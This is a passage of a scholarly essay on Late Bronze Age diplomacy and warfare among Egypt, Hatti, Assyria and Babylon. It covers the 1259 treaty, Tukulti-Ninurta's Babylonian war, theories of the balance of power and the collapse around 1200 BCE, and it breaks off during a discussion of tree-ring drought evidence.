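As far as we know, Egypt under Akhenaten did nothing to save its ally Tushratta of Mitanni. The two courts had been at peace since about 1417, when envoys from Mitanni reached the pharaoh Amenhotep II, and they had sealed the peace with several marriages. Egypt also had good reason to want a strong Mitanni, because it kept the Hittites out of southern Syria. After Mitanni's defeat, Egypt's own vassals faced the Hittites. Ashur-uballit of Assyria gained from the war, and around this time he wrote to Egypt seeking to be treated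 as an equal.

The revived Mitanni lasted roughly half a century. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Tukulti-Ninurta I*, Adad-nirari I of Assyria began to conquer the former Mitannian lands and his son Shalmaneser I completed the conquest. In about 1285 an Assyrian king asked the king of Hatti to call him brother. The Hittite king refused, but conceded that defeating Mitanni had made the Assyrian a Great King.

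### Qadesh and the peace of 1259

Egypt wanted its Syrian vassals back, especially Amurru. In Beckman's reconstruction in *The Ahhiyawa Texts* (2024), the pharaoh Seti I recovered Amurru in about 1290, in a first battle at Qadesh against Muwatalli II of Hatti. But a later Hittite king described this as a betrayal. In his version, the people of Amurru told Muwatalli that they had been vassals "out of affection" and were vassals no longer, and then went over to Egypt.

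In 1274 Seti's son Ramesses II marched north with about 20,000 men and met Muwatalli at Qadesh. Neither army destroyed the other. Afterwards Muwatalli retook Amurru, put his own man on its throne and pushed south as far as Damascus, so Egypt lost what it had fought for. Ramesses returned to Syria in about 1272 and again in 1271, but he could not reverse the result.

Egypt and Hatti made peace in 1259, after Hattusili III had become king of Hatti. He had taken the throne from his nephew Urhi-Teshub, and the king of Assyria refused to recognise him, calling him a mere substitute for a Great King. Hattusili needed another Great King to accept him and could not risk having enemies on two fronts. Ramesses had learned that he could not hold Qadesh even if he reached it.

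Each court wrote its own text of the treaty. The courts then exchanged Akkadian translations, and each copied the one it received, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Good Peace the Hittite Egyptian Treaty*. The clay tablet from Hattusa therefore gives Ramesses' promises in his own voice, and the inscription at the temple of Karnak in Egypt gives Hattusili's. The terms below follow the translations in Milestone Documents' *Egyptian-Hittite Peace Treaty*.

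| Subject | What the kings promised | Did it bind both? |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Never to invade the other's land in order to take anything from it | Yes |
| Attack by an outsider | To send infantry and chariots when the other asks for help | Yes |
| Rebellion | To help destroy subjects who have offended the other king | Yes |
| Succession | To see that Hattusili's son follows him, and to defend the son against his own people | No, only Ramesses |
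| Fugitives | To send back nobles, ordinary people and whole communities | Yes |
| Treatment of those returned | Not to maim them, or destroy their houses, wives or children | Yes |

The non-aggression clause did not set a border between the two kingdoms. The kings seem to have settled that informally, by leaving the land with whoever held it. One clue is a damaged clause in Ramesses' text about Egyptians who flee to Amurru. As scholars restore it, the king of Amurru must seize them and send them to his lord, the king of Hatti, who will return them to Egypt. If the restoration is right, Ramesses gave up his claim to Amurru by accepting the king of Hatti as its overlord.

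The defence clause named no enemy, but Assyria was the obvious one. Under Hattusili's text, a king could send his army instead of coming in person. There is no sign that Egypt ever sent an army to help Hatti against Assyria, even after a serious Hittite defeat a generation later. The clause may still have been useful, since each king could at least assume the other would not join an attack on him.

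Hattusili gained most from the succession clause, which the Biblical Archaeology Society describes as political manoeuvring. He had seized the throne and had no other right to it. Ramesses swore to fight for Hattusili's son and asked for no such guarantee in return. In the Karnak text, Ramesses must even "destroy the land of Hatti" if that is necessary to restore the rightful king.

The clauses on fugitives take up about half of Ramesses' text and address the cause of the war. A king could lose ground in Syria without losing a battle if a town changed masters. Under the treaty, neither king could accept a noble, a town or a district that came over from the other side. If another kingdom changed sides as Amurru had, it would have to be handed back. The amnesty for returned fugitives looks humane, and it probably also made them easier to hand over, since a king who gave up a guest could say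 that he had not sent him to his death.

Ramesses presented the treaty to his own subjects as a Hittite surrender. The inscription at Karnak begins with Hittite envoys arriving to "beg for peace", and it calls Hattusili only the "Great Chief" of Hatti. The text that Ramesses sent to Hattusa calls both men Great Kings and brothers. The two kingdoms never fought each other again, and in about 1246 Ramesses married one of Hattusili's daughters.

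### The ban on trade with Assyria

Once Hatti and Egypt were at peace, the kings of Hatti could turn their attention to Assyria. Some of their measures appear in a treaty that Hattusili's son, Tudhaliya IV, imposed on Shaushgamuwa, king of Amurru. Shaushgamuwa was Tudhaliya's nephew and brother-in-law. Beckman describes the better of the two surviving copies as a rough draft, full of erasures and insertions.

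Tudhaliya lists the kings "who are my equals in rank" as those of Egypt, Babylonia, Assyria and Ahhiyawa. He orders Shaushgamuwa to follow his lead with them. Shaushgamuwa must treat the kings of Egypt and Babylonia as friends if they are Tudhaliya's friends, and as enemies if they become his enemies. Assyria is already an enemy, so Shaushgamuwa must raise troops at once. He must also keep his own merchants out of Assyria and Assyrian merchants out of Amurru. If any Assyrian merchants come, he must seize them and send them to Tudhaliya.

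Tudhaliya was at war with the king of Assyria and still counted him as an equal. Kings recognised this rank even in an enemy.

The scribe then erased the king of Ahhiyawa, a kingdom that most scholars identify with Mycenaean Greece. Beckman suggests that the scribe had copied an older list and noticed too late that it was out of date. Hattusili had written to an Ahhiyawan king as an equal. The historian Trevor Bryce links Ahhiyawa's loss of rank to its loss of Milawanda, its main base on the Anatolian coast, which was back under Hittite control by Tudhaliya's reign. If so, the Hittites removed a king from the list soon after he lost his base near them, though they had kept Mitanni on it long after its defeat, when it was already their vassal.

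A later clause seems to forbid Shaushgamuwa to let any ship of Ahhiyawa go to the king of Assyria. Assyria was inland, so most scholars think the clause refers to goods landed on the Syrian coast and carried overland. Bryce thinks the ships carried Mycenaean fighters looking for someone to hire them, and the clause does follow one about raising an army. Gerd Steiner has restored the broken word to mean "warship", in which case the clause would not mention Ahhiyawa, but few scholars have accepted this.

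Whatever the ships were carrying, the order to stop Assyria's merchants is balancing in the strict sense, because a king tried to weaken a rival by closing a vassal's roads and ports to him. We don't know how much the order hurt Assyria, which could trade by other routes, or how long Amurru obeyed it. Texts from Harbe, an Assyrian town in northern Syria, mention an envoy from Amurru on his way to the Assyrian king at Ashur, probably some years later, so contact between Amurru and Assyria did not end permanently.

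Tudhaliya also rewrote Amurru's history, saying that it had belonged to the king of the Hurrians, the ruler of Mitanni, before Aziru joined Hatti. In fact, Thutmose III had made Amurru part of Egypt's empire, and Aziru was at least nominally the pharaoh's vassal when he defected. By Tudhaliya's time Egypt was an ally and Mitanni no longer mattered, so it was more convenient to say that Hatti had taken Amurru from Mitanni.

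Most of what survives of the treaty concerns rivals for the Hittite throne. Tudhaliya makes Shaushgamuwa swear not to support any other claimant, including the king's brothers and the sons of his father's concubines. He warns him not to follow the example of Masturi, another vassal who had married into the royal family. Masturi owed his position to Muwatalli, but when Hattusili rebelled against Muwatalli's son, Masturi joined the revolt and asked why he should be loyal to a bastard. Tudhaliya calls this treachery, although the revolt had put his own father, Hattusili, on the throne and was the reason he himself was king.

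### Tukulti-Ninurta I takes Babylon

Assyria's next king, Tukulti-Ninurta I, came closer than anyone since Suppiluliuma to destroying another Great King. *Tukultī-Ninurta I* (2014), an entry in the encyclopedia Reallexikon der Assyriologie, dates his 37-year reign to about 1243–1207, or ten years later on a lower chronology.

Tudhaliya sent Tukulti-Ninurta friendly letters at first, but the two were soon at war, and Tukulti-Ninurta beat the Hittites at Nihriya in northern Mesopotamia. They made a peace treaty, but it failed. A second conflict broke out between what was left of Mitanni, now Assyria's satellite, and Carchemish, Hatti's vassal, and it drew in both Great Kings. They negotiated again and probably made another treaty. The World History Encyclopedia credits Tukulti-Ninurta with toppling the Hittite kingdom, which can't be right if the Hittite king was still negotiating with him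 after two conflicts.

In the south he went much further. *The Eponyms of the Babylonian War of Tukultī-Ninurta I* (Bloch 2023) dates the struggle for Babylonia from the king's 13th year onward, using the order of the officials after whom Assyrians named their years. In an inscription (Oracc, *Tukulti-Ninurta I 25*), Tukulti-Ninurta says he captured the Babylonian king Kashtiliash IV in the middle of battle and brought him bound before the god Ashur. A letter from an Assyrian provincial capital suggests that Kashtiliash later travelled with his captor's court, in the company of Kassite women. Tukulti-Ninurta added "King of Karduniash" to his titles, using the Kassite name for Babylonia. In a passage quoted by Soares (2024), he claims to have fixed the border of his land at the Lower Sea, the Persian Gulf.

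At first he installed puppet kings in Babylonia instead of ruling it himself. The first two, Enlil-nadin-shumi and Kadashman-Harbe II, lasted 18 months each, and the third, Adad-shuma-iddina, lasted six years.

The kingdom of Elam, to the east, made their position much worse. A damaged Babylonian chronicle, Livius' *ABC 22 (Chronicle P)*, records two attacks by the Elamite king Kiden-Hutran. In one, he scattered the people of Nippur, destroyed the town of Der and ended Enlil-nadin-shumi's rule. In the other, during Adad-shuma-iddina's reign, he destroyed Isin and inflicted a terrible defeat. Soares thinks that these raids, together with unrest in the south, brought Tukulti-Ninurta back for a second campaign. The Reallexikon der Assyriologie more cautiously says that the third puppet lost his throne for unknown reasons.

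This time Tukulti-Ninurta tore down Babylon's wall, massacred its people and carried off the statue of Marduk, the city's chief god. He appointed governors and, according to the chronicle, controlled the country for seven years. Then Babylonian officers rebelled and put Adad-shuma-usur on his father's throne. In Assyria, one of Tukulti-Ninurta's sons and the officers deposed the king, confined him in the new capital he had named after himself, and killed him. The son appears in the chronicle as Ashur-nasir-apli, probably by mistake for Ashur-nadin-apli, who succeeded Tukulti-Ninurta. According to the Reallexikon, the new capital had probably enraged the old families of Ashur.

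Puppet kings ruled for nine years and governors for seven, which makes about sixteen years if one followed the other. Marduk's statue stayed in Assyria much longer, perhaps 66 years, though the number on the tablet is uncertain.

The other Great Kings did not unite against Assyria after its victory. The Harbe texts also mention envoys from Hatti and Egypt travelling to Tukulti-Ninurta, probably after he had won his war in Babylonia. No record survives of any attempt to make him leave.

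### Why conquests did not last

Distance was the most constant obstacle to ruling the rest. Armies walked and messengers took weeks, so a king campaigning at one end of his empire could do little about the other. Long before Suppiluliuma, a Hittite army sacked Babylon and went home because its king could not govern a city so far away. Muwatalli moved his capital south before the battle of Qadesh to be nearer to Syria. Hattusa, the old capital, was exposed to enemies in the north, and the king had to worry about plots wherever he was absent.

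Vassals made distant conquests practical to hold. A local king already knew his country and collected its taxes, and he needed only a treaty and perhaps a bride from the conqueror. But he had sworn loyalty to the king he feared most, and that could change when another army arrived, so a Great King could lose vassals as quickly as he had taken them from a rival. Amurru went from Egypt to Hatti under Aziru, back to Egypt under Seti, and to Hatti again after 1274.

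Direct rule was the alternative to puppet rulers, but it worked no better in Babylonia. Governors needed garrisons and the help of local officers, who could organise a revolt. Babylonia also had old cities, its own gods and a royal family whose claim to the throne the rebels could support.

Some conquests did last. Mursili II, Suppiluliuma's son, crushed Arzawa in western Anatolia in two seasons and claimed to have deported 66,000 of its people to Hatti. He probably gave most of the land to the neighbouring king of Mira, who had stayed loyal. Arzawa caused no more trouble in his reign. But Mursili was fighting in Anatolia, with no other Great King's army in the way, and he removed the people most likely to rebel, which no king could have done in Babylonia or Egypt.

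Disputes over the throne both helped and ruined conquerors. Suppiluliuma found a rival claimant in Mitanni who was ready to sign a treaty, and a murder in the royal family completed the defeat that his invasion had begun. Hatti made peace with Egypt under a usurper who needed recognition. In Assyria, Tukulti-Ninurta's son killed him after Babylon had rebelled. Victory probably made a coup more likely, because a long war abroad gave officers troops and grievances, and a richer kingdom was worth more to a usurper. Nobody knows whether Assyria would have recovered Babylonia if Tukulti-Ninurta had lived.

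Resistance from rivals mattered most between Egypt and Hatti, since each could send an army into Syria large enough to stop the other. In Babylonia the resistance came from Elam, which wanted plunder and territory for itself and had no evident interest in protecting the other Great Kings. Assyria's own subjects did much more to stop it than the kings at the centre of the system did.

### Did the kings keep a balance?

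Aissaoui argues that the kings checked one another deliberately. Scholars of international relations have disagreed since David Hume about whether ancient states practised balancing, and many treat it as a modern European invention. The main conclusion of Aissaoui's dissertation is that rulers in the ancient Near East were doing it in the second millennium BCE. He adds that if they balanced against one another, they must already have formed a system of states.

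Tudhaliya's trade ban is strong evidence that kings balanced against rivals. The treaty names Assyria as the enemy and sets out the ban alongside a call for troops, so we don't have to guess at the motive. Suppiluliuma's revival of Mitanni is weaker evidence, because he also gained a vassal by it. The peace of 1259 freed the Hittite and Egyptian kings to face other enemies, but neither names Assyria in the text. These cases show that some kings sometimes balanced, but not that balancing was the reason no king ruled the rest.

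*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined outcomes and found no general tendency of state systems towards balance. This can be true even if Aissaoui is right, because kings may try to stop a stronger rival and fail, or leave the work to somebody else, as Akhenaten seems to have done with Mitanni. Babylon kept its independence in the end, but no coalition rescued it. In a self-correcting system, Hatti and Egypt should have moved against Assyria when it conquered a Great Kingdom, but they sent envoys instead. They may have judged, correctly, that Babylonia would exhaust the Assyrians without their help, but it is just as likely that they had troubles of their own.

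The great powers survived mainly because none of them could absorb the land it conquered. Unlike a balance of power, which works as long as rivals are watchful, this safety depended on the conqueror's own weakness, and a king who found a better way to govern conquered land could have ended it.

The long periods of peace need a further explanation, because a king who can't absorb a neighbour can still raid him every summer. Egypt and Mitanni fought repeatedly for most of the fifteenth century, then kept the peace from about 1417 until Suppiluliuma's invasion. Egypt and Hatti fought on and off from the 1330s until 1259. By the time each pair made peace, the two kings had come to accept that neither could destroy the other, to treat each other as equals, and to agree on who owned which part of Syria.

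Each of these seems to have been necessary, but none was enough alone. Egypt and Hatti were evenly matched long before they made peace. Babylon and Assyria recognised each other's kings and even intermarried, but they had no lasting agreement on their border and fought over it for generations. Hatti and Mitanni stayed at peace for decades without a settlement only because Hatti was busy with invasions at home, and Hatti attacked Mitanni as soon as it recovered.

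A settlement also seems to have outlasted the conditions that produced it. Hatti grew weaker after 1259, and Egypt did not take advantage. A realist would reply that Egypt benefited from having Hatti keep Assyria away from the Syrian coast, which is plausible and hard to rule out. The three conditions are also hard to test. There are only a handful of pairs of kings to compare, and historians infer that two kings accepted a balance partly from the fact that they stopped fighting, so the evidence for the cause is partly the effect itself.

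Two cases suggest that treaties were an unreliable check. Hatti and Assyria made peace after the battle of Nihriya but were soon in conflict again through their dependants. Egypt and Hatti had sworn a treaty generations before the Hittite king Suppiluliuma attacked Egyptian territory, and the oath did not stop him even though it was sacred. His son Mursili II later found the treaty and told the gods in his prayers that the plague then killing his people was punishment for breaking it.

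Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, is more pessimistic about treaties of any kind. He argues that systems with exactly three great powers are especially violent. When one suddenly declines, the other two race to seize its lands, because whichever holds back will face a rival too strong to resist.

He gives an example in which three powers have nine, six and three points of strength, and the stronger of two allies takes two thirds of the loser's points. If the weakest helps the strongest destroy the middle power, it ends up with five points against thirteen. If it helps the middle power destroy the strongest, it ends up with six against twelve. The second result is less bad, so the two weaker powers should ally against the strongest. The same arithmetic explains the race, because three unclaimed points are worth having in themselves and worth even more if the enemy would otherwise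 get them.

Motin tests this on the Hellenistic kingdoms of the third century BCE and on two periods of Chinese history. He leaves out the ancient Near East because he thinks Wilkinson and those who build on his work identify great powers by looser standards than he does. Applying his argument to Mitanni is therefore a stretch, especially since there were more than three powers at the time and Assyria became one only by taking part in the partition.

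With that caution, much of the story fits. As soon as Tushratta was dead, Assyria and Alshe took what they could of Mitanni, and Suppiluliuma hurried to put his own candidate on its throne before they took the rest. Babylonia suffered a similar fate a century later, when the Elamites invaded from the east after Assyria had broken its power. Mitanni's fate also counts against R. Harrison Wagner's more hopeful theory, which Motin discusses. Wagner reasons that in a system of three powers the third will always rescue the victim of an attack, because the attacker's victory would endanger it too. Egypt did nothing to rescue Mitanni, even though it faced that danger.

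When Hatti defeated Mitanni, Suppiluliuma kept the Euphrates fortresses and gave the rest back to a Mitannian prince, because a buffer was worth more to him than a province he would have to garrison. Motin's points are as useful to the winner as they were to the loser, but conquered land in the Late Bronze Age was usually worth much less to the conqueror than to the ruler who lost it. Motin's argument also predicts a race for Hatti's lands when Hatti fell around 1200. Assyria was just across the Euphrates and Egypt still had troops in Canaan, yet neither took over Anatolia.

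## What fell and what survived

As far as we know, no other Great King conquered Hatti. Its court left the capital, its last known king disappears from the texts, and about a generation later the people at Hattusa had stopped making even Hittite pottery. Of the other states, some ended in very different ways between about 1210 and 1130 BCE, and others survived.

### Hatti and Carchemish

Suppiluliuma II, a son of Tudhaliya IV, is the last Hittite king historians can be sure of. Talmi-Teshub, king of Carchemish, swore in a treaty to protect Suppiluliuma and his son, but we know nothing else about any son. A few scholars think another Tudhaliya reigned after Suppiluliuma. Their evidence is a seal impression that may instead belong to Tudhaliya IV and an inscription on a silver bowl that nobody can date securely.

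The official buildings of Hattusa were carefully emptied. De Martino (2018), in *The Fall of the Hittite Kingdom*, follows the excavator Jürgen Seeher in attributing this to the court. There are no smashed pots or dropped goods, which looters would have left, and no traces of fighting, and the houses did not burn. Few tablets date from Suppiluliuma's reign, perhaps because the court took the important ones with it. Fire later destroyed some of the monumental buildings, but according to the Biblical Archaeology Society the city was by then probably "little more than a ghost town".

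Muwatalli II had also moved the court away from Hattusa, but he left a high official in charge and the city remained important. This time only small areas stayed in use. The remaining inhabitants blocked some of the gates, presumably because they could no longer guard the whole wall. At first some of their pottery was still wheel-made, but about a generation later it was all handmade. Seeher suspects that the newcomers to the city were Kaska, tribes from northern Anatolia who had long troubled the Hittites. Scholars have suggested several places further south where the court might have gone, but de Martino finds no convincing evidence for any of them.

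Some provinces suffered more than others. At Sarissa, east of the capital, fire destroyed part of the city and very few people lived there afterwards. Kaman-Kalehöyük, in central Anatolia, seems to have suffered no destruction. Before Hatti fell, people at Kinet Höyük, on the south-eastern coast, ate large fish that professional fishermen presumably caught in the open sea. Afterwards, they lived mainly by farming. De Martino suggests the sea had become too dangerous for the fishermen.

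Part of the Hittite state survived at Carchemish, the seat of the Hittite viceroys in Syria, though it was much smaller than the empire and did not rule central Anatolia. Its king Kuzi-Teshub took the title of Great King once there was no longer one in Hattusa, and he enlarged his territory. In the twelfth century Carchemish controlled Malatya, on the upper Euphrates. Cuneiform and the Hittite language disappeared with the old court, but the kings of Carchemish and their neighbours continued to carve inscriptions in Luwian, a related language with its own hieroglyphs.

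No Hittite document dates the end of the kingdom, so scholars rely on texts from elsewhere. The pharaoh Ramesses III claims that invaders had overcome Hatti by his eighth year. Historians put the start of his reign in 1195, 1187 or 1184, so his eighth year fell between about 1188 and 1177. A tablet from Ugarit may record a solar eclipse in January 1192, and none of the tablets found there mentions the fall of Hatti. De Martino therefore dates the fall to between about 1190 and 1180. Curry (2025), in *The ancient empire that civilization forgot*, says people left Hattusa around 1180.

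De Martino also thinks Hatti probably fell before Ugarit did. But if Ugarit's scribes would have mentioned such a disaster before 1192, they should have mentioned it afterwards too, so their silence counts against his view.

### The last letters of Ugarit

Ugarit's last king, Ammurapi, came to the throne young. The king of Hatti complained in a letter to the city's governor that Ammurapi knew nothing. He also wrote that he wanted to question a man called Ibnadushu about the Shikila, a people who lived on ships and had kidnapped him.

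The letters from the following years are undated. Torrecilla (2025) arranges them by content in *Los ‘Pueblos del Mar’ y la caída del reino de Ugarit*, so their order is partly a guess. The first trouble was hunger. The pharaoh Merneptah's court sent Ugarit about 7,000 dried fish, and Ammurapi later asked another pharaoh, Seti II, for grain "to save my life", according to the magazine Archaeology.

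Then enemy ships arrived. Eshuwara, the governor of Alashiya (Cyprus), warned the king of Ugarit that 20 of them had left the island and he did not know where they were. Ugarit had apparently blamed him for earlier raids, and he replied that Ugarit's own people and ships were responsible. Ammurapi of Ugarit told the king of Alashiya that the enemy had burned his towns. He could not defend them because the Hittites had ordered his troops and chariots to Hatti and his ships to the coast of Lukka, in south-western Anatolia. He counted only seven enemy ships, but they had done great damage.

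Ammurapi also asked Carchemish for help. Its king advised him to surround his towns with walls, bring his troops and chariots inside and watch for the enemy. Amurru seemed more willing to help. One of its officials, Parsu, scolded Ammurapi for sending no news but declared that Amurru and Ugarit were one and offered him ships. In another letter, the king of Amurru lamented that the god Baal had killed many of his nobles and soldiers. Torrecilla reads this as news of a lost battle, which would explain why the offer led to little more.

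By the time Ammurapi wrote to Carchemish again, the enemy had landed at Ra'shu, a few kilometres from his capital, and had sent an advance guard towards the city. He begged for troops and chariots. Excavators found this letter at Ugarit, and de Martino concludes that it was never sent, though it could be a copy that Ammurapi's scribes kept.

The Hittite official Urhi-Teshub then wrote that the king of Carchemish was back from Hatti and that help was coming quickly. He told the people of Ugarit to defend the city until it arrived. He addressed the letter to "the great men and the elders", including the merchant Urtenu, rather than to King Ammurapi. Torrecilla wonders whether the king was already dead or deposed, but admits that this is speculation. If the relief force ever set out, it came too late.

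Another letter from this period, addressed to an unnamed master, reports that the enemy has sacked the writer's town, burned the grain on its threshing floors and ruined its vineyards. Some accounts take this to describe the fall of Ugarit itself, but Torrecilla attributes the letter to another, unidentified town in the kingdom.

The attackers burned nearly all of Ugarit. In one residential quarter archaeologists found 32 arrowheads, twelve of them in streets and open spaces, so the defenders probably fought from house to house. Squatters used some of the ruins, but nobody resettled the city properly until the Persian period, more than 600 years later. Its dynasty, its port and its own cuneiform alphabet all disappeared.

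The date of Ugarit's fall is fairly secure. The latest datable letter found there came from an Egyptian official, Beya, who died in about 1192 on the low chronology or 1200 on the one Torrecilla uses. Most scholars think the city had fallen by Ramesses III's eighth year. It's much harder to say whether Ugarit or Hatti fell first. Torrecilla suspects it was Ugarit, because Hittite officials were still writing to it in what look like its last days. But those officials could have been serving a king who had already left Hattusa.

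### Greece and Cyprus

In Greece, fire destroyed the palaces of Mycenae, Tiryns, Pylos and Thebes. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, attributes the destruction at Pylos and at the fortress of Midea to warfare. Weapons lay scattered through the palace at Pylos, and excavators found about 50 at Midea, mainly arrowheads. At Mycenae, early excavators dug through much of the burnt debris without recording it, so the cause of the fire is unknown. Somebody largely emptied the fortress of Gla before burning its gates and main building, much as happened at Hattusa.

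Palace officials in Greece kept their accounts in a script called Linear B, and once the palaces were gone nobody needed it. The Greek language survived, but Greeks did not write again for several centuries. In the Peloponnese, people abandoned as many as 90 per cent of the smaller settlements. Others stayed among the ruins of Tiryns and Mycenae and tried to rebuild. Archaeologists rely mostly on changes in pottery to date these events, so they can't determine the exact years. Pylos probably burned somewhat later than Mycenae and Tiryns, perhaps after 1190.

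Ramesses III included Alashiya among the lands that the invaders had overcome, but archaeologists have found little destruction on Cyprus. The clearest case of destruction is the coastal settlement of Maa-Palaeokastro, which attackers destroyed. Its people rebuilt it and later left peacefully. People abandoned several other towns without a fight, while the cities of Kition and Paphos prospered. At Kition, the excavator Vassos Karageorghis found major rebuilding and "no evidence of violent destruction".

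### Egypt, Assyria and Babylon

Egypt kept its king, capital and writing, and Ramesses III beat the invaders. But over the next several decades Egypt lost its empire in the Levant, often without a battle. The garrison at Aphek had already burned at the end of the thirteenth century, probably in an attack, and local Canaanites took over the site. At Tel Mor the Egyptians rebuilt their fort after a fire, rebuilt it again after it collapsed (it stood on sand), and eventually left. In *Destruction and the Fall of Egyptian Hegemony over the Southern Levant*, Millek suggests that Egyptian rule there lasted in some form until Ramesses VI (about 1145 to 1137). Radiocarbon dates the burning of the Egyptian gate at Jaffa even later, to between 1134 and 1115.

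Assyria had lost control of Babylonia before Hatti fell, but it kept its monarchy, its capital and its scribes. It also still followed events in Hatti. In an unpublished text from Tell Sabi Abyad, in northern Syria, a man called Ili-ipadda asks for news of Hatti, and some scholars think that word of the crisis had just reached the Assyrian court. Assyria kept fighting in Babylonia and Anatolia during the twelfth century and withdrew to its heartland only in the eleventh.

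The Kassite dynasty in Babylon fell differently. It had returned to power after the Assyrian occupation and ruled without a break through the years around 1200. In 1158 the Assyrians attacked, and then the Elamites invaded and deposed the king. Three years later the Elamites captured his successor, Enlil-nadin-ahi, the last of the dynasty. A Babylonian king list gives the length of each reign, so these dates are among the firmest in the period.

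Two neighbours conquered Babylonia a generation after Hatti disappeared. The Elamites did not stay to govern, and within a few years a new dynasty from the city of Isin ruled there. Babylonian scribes were still recording land sales in cuneiform on stone monuments in the early eleventh century.

### How many cities burned

The popular picture of this period is much more violent. In *The End of the Bronze Age* (1993), the historian Robert Drews argued that almost every important city in the eastern Mediterranean was destroyed within 40 or 50 years. His map marked 47 sites, and later authors drew similar maps.

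Ramesses III's inscription encouraged this view. He wrote that no land could withstand the invaders and listed Hatti, Carchemish and Alashiya (Cyprus) among their victims. But Carchemish was untouched, and Cyprus came through fairly well. Millek also cites an argument that the Egyptian verb in this passage means "split apart", not "destroyed". The inscription clearly describes only Amurru as devastated, and Ramesses had boasted three years earlier of reducing it to ashes himself.

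Millek checked the excavation reports for every destruction that scholars had dated to about 1200. He found 153 claimed destructions at 148 sites and rejected 94 of the claims, or 61 per cent. He rejected 31 of the 60 destructions that Drews had claimed.

| Why Millek rejected them | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The destruction happened well before or after 1200 | 33 | Hazor, in northern Israel, burned in about 1250 |
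| The evidence was too thin | 35 | The burnt layer at Acco was ash from a kiln |
| Excavation reports do not support the claim | 26 | Drews listed Kition, citing the article in which Karageorghis denied it |

That leaves 59 real destructions, most of them limited. In Millek's appendix, only eight wrecked a whole site, and often a single building burned. At Emar, on the Euphrates, only the monumental buildings burned, while the houses stood empty and undamaged. In 36 cases, Millek can't name a cause.

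Both the dates and the damage are uncertain. A team led by David Kaniewski used radiocarbon to date the fall of Gibala, a town in the kingdom of Ugarit, to between 1194 and 1190 BC. Knapp and Manning (2016) reanalysed the same eight measurements in *Crisis in Context* and got a most likely range of 1182 to 1111. Specialists also disagree about whether the town fell. De Martino and Torrecilla accept that it was destroyed, but Millek says that most of its buildings show no burning.

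Millek's recount seriously weakens Drews's case, but some of the 94 cases he rejects were real destructions that happened at other dates. He counts a destruction as belonging to 1200 only if it happened between 1225 and 1175. By his own dates, at least eleven of the southern Levantine cases that he calls misdated took place between about 1150 and 1100, when Egypt was losing the region. They include the destruction of the city of Lachish and of an Egyptian garrison at Tel Sera'. These later destructions count against a single catastrophe around 1200, but they fit a slower breakdown quite well.

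He also argues that the years around 1200 were no more violent than the centuries before. He points to the partition of Mitanni and to the Syrian city of Qatna, which Suppiluliuma I probably destroyed. This part of his case is weaker because, as he says, nobody has made a comparable count for any earlier period, so we can't tell whether 59 destructions in 50 years was unusual.

### Collapse or transformation

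The archaeologist Eric Cline's book *1177 B.C.: The Year Civilization Collapsed* (2014) made that year famous. Cline uses the date, which is Ramesses III's eighth year on the chronology he follows, as shorthand for a longer crisis. Knapp and Manning praise his reading of the documents but call his exact dates best guesses that rest partly on circular reasoning. They place the changes over nearly a century and a half, from the middle or late thirteenth century to the end of the twelfth, and doubt that one explanation could cover all of them.

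Some scholars prefer "transformation" or "transition" to "collapse". The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt went furthest, arguing that ancient states do not collapse at all if collapse means the complete end of a political system and its civilization. These scholars have good evidence. Kition rebuilt, Carchemish expanded and Babylon soon had a new dynasty. Trade did not simply stop either. Imports of Cypriot pottery to the southern Levant had mostly ended by about 1300, and Mycenaean imports by about 1250, so the disasters around 1200 can't have caused that decline. Tin and Sardinian lead continued to arrive after those disasters.

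In *Resilience and Rebirth*, an excerpt from his sequel *After 1177 B.C.*, Cline (2024) replies that Eisenstadt's strict definition does fit two cases, the Hittites and the Mycenaeans. He compares eight societies and finds that each took its own path. The Assyrians and Babylonians were resilient, while the Cypriots and Phoenicians (the people of the Lebanese coast) transformed themselves. He also objects that speaking only of transformation hides how much people may have suffered.

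This fits the evidence better than either a general catastrophe or a gentle transition. Millek's recount doesn't contradict it, because burnt buildings are a poor measure of whether a state collapsed. Hatti lost its government when the court left Hattusa, before anyone set fire to the city, and Egyptian rule continued after the palace at Tel Mor burned. Government, population and exchange are better measures, and by the first two, the Hittite heartland, Ugarit and the Mycenaean palaces clearly collapsed.

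The collapse also brought down fewer of the Great Kings than its reputation suggests. Of the four kingdoms left after Mitanni's fall, only Hatti collapsed. Babylon's dynasty fell to invaders half a century later, and Egypt and Assyria survived. The other losses were among vassals, such as Ugarit, and in Greece, where the one ruler who might have counted as a Great King had already dropped off the Hittite list of Great Kings.

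| State | Outcome | What it lost | What lasted | Date (BCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatti | Collapse | Dynasty, capital, cuneiform, rule over Anatolia | Luwian writing and smaller kingdoms in the south-east | c. 1190–1180, inferred from foreign texts |
| Carchemish | Survival and growth | Its Hittite overlord | City, ruling house, a claim to be Great King | No break around 1200 |
| Ugarit | Destruction by attack | Dynasty, port, population, alphabet | Squatters in the ruins | Between c. 1192 and 1177 |
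| Mycenaean palaces | Collapse | Palace government, Linear B, many villages | Greek language, some towns | c. 1200–1180, from pottery |
| Cyprus | Transformation | Several towns | Kition and Paphos | Gradual |
| Egypt | Retreat | Empire in the Levant | Monarchy, capital, writing | Mostly c. 1150–1115 |
| Assyria | Survival, then contraction | Babylonia, later its outer lands | Monarchy, capital, writing | Babylonia before 1200, the rest by c. 1050 |
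| Babylon | Conquest | Kassite dynasty | City, kingship, cuneiform | 1158–1155, from a king list |

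## Drought, invasion and the other proposed causes

Egypt, Assyria and Babylon survived whatever brought down Hatti. Scholars have proposed drought, invaders, earthquakes, disease and revolt as causes, and most now combine several of these. To count as a cause, a shock must have happened shortly before the damage and reached the places that suffered. Since these kingdoms were rivals, it also matters whether their rivalry caused the shock, made it worse or had nothing to do with it.

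### Three dry years in Anatolia

In 1966 Carpenter argued that drought and famine had driven people out of parts of Greece and Anatolia. In 1982 Weiss searched the records of 35 modern weather stations for a similar drought and found one, in January 1972, that had hit roughly the same places. Knapp and Manning note that Weiss admitted this proved nothing about 1200 BCE. In 1982 nobody had a year-by-year record of ancient rainfall in the region.

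Juniper logs excavated at Gordion, about 230 km west of Hattusa, have since supplied one. Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023) studied them in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*. Researchers had already matched the patterns of wide and narrow rings across the logs to build a continuous sequence from about 1775 to 748 BCE, accurate to about three years. About 18 of the trees were alive in 1200 BCE.

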